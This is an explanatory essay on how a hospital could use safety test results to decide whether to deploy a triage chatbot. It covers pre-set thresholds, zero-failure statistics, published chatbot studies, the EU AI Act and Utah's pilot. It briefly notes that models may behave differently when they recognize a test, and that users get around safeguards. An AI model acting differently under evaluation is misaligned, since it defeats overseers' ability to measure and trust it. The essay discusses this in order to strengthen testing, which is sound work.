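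Neither law requires the hypothetical hospital to publish its own test of a chatbot, so it will have to commit itself to publishing. The best time to do so is before the results arrive, when nobody knows whom they will embarrass. Its contract with the evaluator could set a publication date and list the permitted grounds for redaction. The evaluator could then publish its report separately, as SecureBio has done with some of its assessments, so that readers don't have to rely on the hospital's press office for an account of what the test found.

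## Using results to decide on deployment

The invented hospital group has tested its leading chatbot, and the results look good, but they only describe how one version behaved in one set of conversations. Someone still has to decide whether that is good enough for patients to rely on. The evaluator cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how much risk the hospital will accept and what patients would do without the chatbot.

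### What a score leaves open

The decision to deploy needs a threshold that is set before the test. A usable threshold sets the highest acceptable rate of dangerous answers and defines "dangerous" precisely enough that two clinicians would usually agree on which answers qualify. "The chatbot must be safe" is too vague, because a manager can claim that almost any result meets it.

The hospital also needs a margin for uncertainty, someone to make the decision, and a plan in case that decision is wrong. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice sets out much the same expectations for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Its text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, does not cover hospitals, but a hospital could borrow from it.

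Under the Code, the safety margin has to allow for improvements to a model after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out everything it can do, and for users who get around its safeguards. The hospital has its own reasons for a margin, since clinicians may have overlooked a dangerous answer while grading and real patients may write less clearly than the testers did. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

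The Code suggests that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. In the hospital, the manager who promised the board a launch date should therefore not approve the launch. A senior clinician with the power to refuse would be a better choice. One named person should make the decision, because each member of a committee can assume that somebody else has read the report.

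After a good result, the easiest thing to neglect is planning what to do if the decision to deploy proves wrong. Developers who sign the Code must describe the conditions under which their reasons for release would no longer hold, and must reconsider after a serious incident, a near miss or an important change to the model. They may then have to restrict or withdraw the model. The hospital can withdraw its chatbot only if patients have another source of advice to return to. If it has dismissed its advice-line nurses to pay for the chatbot, withdrawing the chatbot would leave callers with nobody to advise them, and managers would be tempted to tolerate faults they would once have rejected.

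### Why the threshold comes before the test

CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, points out that developers who define acceptable risk in advance can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. This matters even if everyone is honest. Suppose the chatbot tells a test patient with a heart attack to rest. The managers reread the conversation, notice that the patient described the pain confusingly, and conclude that the case was unfair. They may be right. But nobody rereads the successful conversations to look for unusually easy cases, so the corrections only make the chatbot look safer.

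A threshold that can never move can also cause problems. The test might show that the definition of "dangerous" wrongly counted sensible advice as a failure. If half the nurses later resign and patients wait much longer for advice, the hospital may reasonably accept a chatbot that it would have rejected when the phones were well staffed. A limit can also become too lenient, as the UK AI Security Institute discovered when it kept an internet connection that had been acceptable with weaker models.

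The hospital could allow changes to the threshold but make them difficult to abuse. Anyone proposing a looser threshold would have to give written reasons to someone who does not gain from the launch, and the chatbot would then have to meet the new threshold on fresh conversations. The report would give the result under both thresholds. A stricter threshold could take effect at once, since delaying the launch does less damage if the nurse line is still running.

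### No dangerous answers in 300 conversations

Suppose clinicians grade 300 test conversations and find no dangerous answer. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the chatbot gave a dangerous answer in 1% of conversations, the probability of getting through 300 without one would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. A chatbot with a higher rate would be even less likely to produce a clean result. Statisticians therefore give about 1% as the upper limit, with 95% confidence. The usual shortcut is to divide three by the number of conversations, which here gives 3 ÷ 300 = 1%. It works because the rate *p* that leaves a 5% chance of no failures in *n* conversations satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and for small rates this makes *p* roughly 3/*n*.

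If patients have 100,000 conversations a month with the chatbot, a 1% rate means 1,000 dangerous answers a month. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be far lower, but the managers can't determine from the test how much lower. A chatbot with a rate of 0.1% would get through 300 test conversations without a failure about 74% of the time, and would then give 100 dangerous answers a month.

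More testing narrows the range slowly. Lowering the ceiling to 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure, or about 4,700 if one of them goes wrong. If the hospital requires 3,000 conversations without a failure, it may reject a chatbot that is good enough. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the ceiling, would fail that test about 78% of the time.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital, funded by Google's parent company, in which physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set beforehand. With only 98 conversations, the true rate of necessary stops could still be about 3%, or one in 33. The physicians also corrected or added to as many as six of the conversations, so the absence of safety stops does not mean that the chatbot needed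 no help.

#### When 300 conversations are not really 300

The calculation assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble the ones patients will have. A study of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, shows what can happen when these assumptions fail. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 descriptions of patients and presented each one in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race and whether a relative had played down the symptoms. Three physicians had already decided how urgently each patient needed care. Among the cases with a single right answer, 64 responses were to emergencies, and in 33 of those ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

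The 64 responses came from only two medical situations, so the result doesn't show that the system misses half of all emergencies. A severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, accounted for the other five. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, all 128 responses were urgent enough.

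A tester who used only those four textbook emergencies would have seen no failures in 128 attempts and calculated a ceiling of about 2% on the failure rate. The failure rate for the asthma patient was 88%. Adding more variations of the stroke case would have lowered the calculated ceiling without revealing this failure. The hospital should therefore count how many different medical situations its 300 conversations cover, and be wary of the 1% figure if most of the conversations are variations on a few situations.

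Safeguards can be just as inconsistent. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. A test that used only one of these descriptions would have suggested that the banner always appears for such a patient or that it never does.

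Ramaswamy and colleagues used written cases and required the chatbot to pick one of four levels of urgency, so it might have given more warnings in an ordinary conversation. OpenAI may also have changed the product since. The study is therefore more useful as an example of how a test can mislead than as evidence of how ChatGPT Health performs today.

### The gap between the test and its use

The problem is older than chatbots. *How Medical AI Devices are Evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the review mentioned earlier, found no reported multi-site assessment for 93 of 130 medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2015 to 2020. Some of the 93 may have had an assessment that nobody reported, but a hospital buying the device could not have known. According to Stanford HAI, few of the devices had been tested in real clinical settings, where doctors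 compared the software's recommendations with their own judgement.

The researchers then showed why the number of sites matters. According to PharmaNewsIntel's *Medical AI Device Evaluation Process Could Mask Vulnerabilities*, they found that models that performed well on patients at the US National Institutes of Health did much worse on patients at Stanford and at a hospital in Boston. Stanford HAI's *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (2022) notes that the FDA had called for monitoring devices on their intended patients and testing them with clinicians involved. The figures describe older devices, not what the FDA approves today. But the invented hospital faces the same risk if its developer offers results from another hospital, whose patients may be younger, richer or more fluent in English.

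A chatbot for the public adds another uncertainty, because the patient decides what to do with the advice. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 study in which 600 people in Germany each received one of 27 descriptions of symptoms, written by real patients while they were deciding whether to seek care. Each participant chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and treating the problem at home, then read advice from one of two products and chose again.

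| Source of advice | Correct choices before | Correct choices after |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, an app designed to assess symptoms | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Ada on its own had got 19 of the 27 cases right (70%), so people who used it got most of the benefit but not all. ChatGPT's advice made no measurable difference. The participants read answers that the researchers had obtained in advance and could not ask follow-up questions, and today's products are different. Still, the experiment measured whether people make better decisions after getting the advice, which the hospital needs to know. Direct evidence of this is scarce. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a research review, found that studies of whether people follow chatbots' advice relied largely on what people said they intended to do.

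A larger and more recent study suggests one way to close part of the gap. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, let 13,917 consenting Fitbit app users discuss their own symptoms with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four kept asking for more detail about the symptoms and were on average about 28% more accurate.

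How the chatbot chose its questions made little difference. Versions that used the standard questions from medical training listed the right diagnosis among their top five in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for versions that made up their own questions, a gap that could be due to chance. Physicians who read the same conversations did worse than the chatbot, but they could not ask questions of their own.

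Breda and colleagues mostly worked at Google. They could check the chatbot's accuracy only for the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, a group that largely excludes people who stayed at home, including any who should have gone to hospital. The study also measured diagnosis, whereas the invented hospital wants to know whether patients end up in the right place. The study does show that a disappointing test need not lead to a simple yes or no on deployment. In Bean and colleagues' British study, people often left out information the models needed. A hospital that saw the same thing in its own test could have the chatbot ask for the missing details and then test it again.

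### Releasing too early and waiting too long

If the hospital launches a dangerous chatbot, the patients who follow its advice suffer first. Some will stay at home with an illness that needs treatment that day. The harm may fall mainly on a group whose poor results were hidden by a good average. People who never used the chatbot can suffer too if needless visits fill the emergency department. ChatGPT Health also recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses about patients who could safely have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to an emergency department.

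Withholding a useful chatbot also harms people, such as callers who give up after forty minutes on hold, patients with no family doctor, and parents awake with a sick child at three in the morning. These people are harder to identify, and even a death is hard to trace to a hospital's decision not to launch a chatbot, but a patient misled by one can sue or talk to a newspaper. Managers who fear blame therefore have a reason to wait too long, while those who have promised savings have a reason to launch too soon, and these pressures may not cancel out.

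One argument for delaying a hospital chatbot is that the benefit of a new chatbot is often unproven. If people choose no better with its advice than without it, as with ChatGPT in the German experiment, they lose little by waiting. This is a better argument for caution than saying that the hospital can always launch next year but nobody can undo a death, because deaths during the year of waiting can't be undone either.

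The comparison depends heavily on what patients would do otherwise. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports a study in which physicians put 222 questions to each of four public chatbots and graded the 888 answers. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. Let *p* be the rate of dangerous answers from the hospital's chatbot, *n* the nurses' rate, and *g* the rate for public chatbots. If a share *f* of the people who use the hospital's chatbot would otherwise have called a nurse, and the rest would have asked a public chatbot, launching it reduces the number of dangerous answers when

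*p* < *f* × *n* + (1 − *f*) × *g*

Suppose the hospital's chatbot is as bad as the test allows, with *p* at 1%, and nurses never make a mistake. If *g* is 5%, the launch would still reduce the total as long as more than a fifth of the hospital chatbot's users would otherwise have asked a public chatbot.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because developers have since replaced the models tested in the 2025 study, and the physicians may have meant something different by "unsafe" than the hospital means by "dangerous". To judge whether 1% is alarming or an improvement, the hospital would have to ask its patients where they now get advice and grade a sample of its nurses' calls by the same rules it uses for the chatbot.

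The total also does not show that the hospital's chatbot shifts risk from people who would otherwise have asked a public chatbot to people who would have called an excellent nurse. The hospital could avoid much of this by keeping the nurse line as easy to reach as the chatbot. If it instead makes callers go through the chatbot to reach a nurse, it is reducing the danger to some patients by imposing it on others, and it owes those put at greater risk a better reason than saving on wages.

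### How results govern release now

#### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act will require developers of high-risk AI systems to do much of this. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires them to test a system before it goes on the market, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. They must reduce the risks as far as is technically feasible, and any remaining risk must be one they judge acceptable. They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, and keep reviewing the risks for as long as the system is in use.

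The word "probabilistic" is welcome because it discourages developers from treating zero observed failures as proof of safety. But the article gives no figures, so a developer could set a lenient threshold, meet it and describe the remaining risk as acceptable. Technical standards are supposed to make the requirements more precise, but most do not exist yet.

That is one reason why the European Union has postponed these rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which it updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard for high-risk systems only in October 2026. An amendment that lawmakers adopted in May 2026 moved the dates:

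- **December 2, 2027:** the rules begin to apply to high-risk systems in the areas that the Act lists in its Annex III.
- **August 2, 2028:** they begin to apply to AI in products that other European safety laws already regulate.

A chatbot that sorts patients by urgency could fall into either group, depending partly on whether it counts as a medical device. A European hospital that bought one today could not rely on the Act's testing requirements for at least another year, although existing medical device laws might apply. The hospital could still ask the developer which thresholds it set and when.

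#### Developers' own safety frameworks

For the most powerful general-purpose models, release decisions depend mainly on frameworks that developers write themselves. The Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and to release a model only if they find the risks acceptable. METR (2025) published a free template for such a framework, drawn mainly from the Code.

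Results sometimes change a release. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model had proved exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Instead, it gave access to a limited group of organizations that could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important systems. A restricted release can reduce the harms of both waiting and releasing, since defenders get the tool before most attackers do. Those left out include small organizations that also have systems to defend.

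Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, which counts against the view that such frameworks are only for show. But the company ran the tests, interpreted them and chose the remedy, and a competitor with a similar model could have chosen differently. CSET found in July 2025 that developers had left their thresholds for acceptable risk almost entirely undefined, which gave them wide discretion over release. Even a developer with a defined threshold may disagree with outsiders about whether a model has crossed it, as Anthropic and METR did over automated research.

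The Code narrows this discretion, but developers still decide how much risk is acceptable. They must explain their reasons to the European AI Office, which at least gives someone outside the company a chance to object. Meta announced that it would not sign the Code.

#### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has chosen to let a product into use in stages. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients, for fees that start at $4.99 a month. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Physicians check its work in three stages:

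| Patients | What the physician does | Most serious errors the record could hide, if physicians have found none |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% after 100 patients |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each prescription afterwards | 0.6% after 500 patients |
| From then on | Checks a sample every week | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column applies the hospital's arithmetic to Utah's numbers. After 100 patients without a serious error, physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, although as many as 3% could still be seriously wrong. That is probably tolerable for an acne cream, because the worst outcome is usually a rash that another doctor can treat, but it would be reckless for chest pain. How long each stage should last therefore depends on how bad a mistake could be and whether anyone could correct it in time.

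A pilot should also move to the next stage only if the results were good, not merely because enough patients have passed through. If physicians had to reject several of the first 100 prescriptions, the developer should fix the fault and then restart the count.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) assigns responsibility more clearly than many product launches do. The pilot lasts twelve months from the day the product becomes available. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's output causes, and it must show those terms to the state before starting. It must also follow an agreed safety protocol, which can change only with the written consent of all parties. It may not sell patients' data but may give it to auditors whom the state has vetted.

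The state grants only an exemption from certain rules. It does not endorse the product, and Nolla may not suggest in its advertising that the state does. This precaution is sensible because many patients would take "approved by Utah" to mean that Utah had found the system safe.

The hospital could use a similar plan with a much longer first stage. A nurse would read each of the chatbot's answers before the patient saw it, and the hospital would count every answer she had to correct as a failure. This review would protect patients and extend the test to real complaints instead of invented ones. The nurses would have to stay alert, because after hundreds of good answers, people tend to approve the next one without reading it properly. The hospital should occasionally insert a wrong answer to see whether the nurses catch it, and make sure that it never reaches a patient.

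### Does passing a test give false assurance?

Some critics fear that tests of this kind mainly help developers sell unsafe products. They use "safetywashing" for any safety claim that overstates the evidence behind it. *Safetywashing* (2024) uses the word more narrowly, for the practice, described earlier, of presenting a more capable model as a safer one.

The wider complaint is that passing a test changes how people behave. Once the hospital announces that its chatbot has passed a safety test, nurses may check its answers less carefully, and a patient who is getting worse may trust its advice for longer than she would have trusted a website. The chatbot could then do more harm than an identical one that had never been tested. The score may also make it easier for managers to defend a bad decision to launch, even if they would have launched anyway.

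ChatGPT Health lends some support to this worry. OpenAI developed it alongside its own medical AI benchmark, HealthBench, which includes emergencies. An outside team still found serious errors in the product within weeks of its launch. A user who had heard about the benchmark might reasonably have expected the product to recognize a severe asthma attack.

But the outside team found those errors by testing. Without tests, the public would have had only OpenAI's claims and a growing number of anecdotes. Giving up tests because companies exaggerate the results would benefit the companies with the most to hide. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that such products "should not be deployed on trust alone" and suggest that they may need safety evaluations before release, as medical devices do.

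This reply is a convincing argument against abolishing testing, but it doesn't excuse a weak test. If the managers cannot name a result that would have stopped the launch, the test served only as publicity. Asking the same question also exposes the misuse that *Safetywashing* describes. A developer whose safety score rises with every more capable model can ask how the benchmark would have shown a decline in safety. If the score would have risen anyway, the developer should not cite it as evidence of safety.

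The hospital also has to word its own claims carefully, whatever it publishes about the test as a whole. "Clinically proven safe" would be false. It could say that clinicians found no dangerous answers in 300 test conversations, that the true rate could still be as high as one in 100, and that patients can speak to a nurse at any time.
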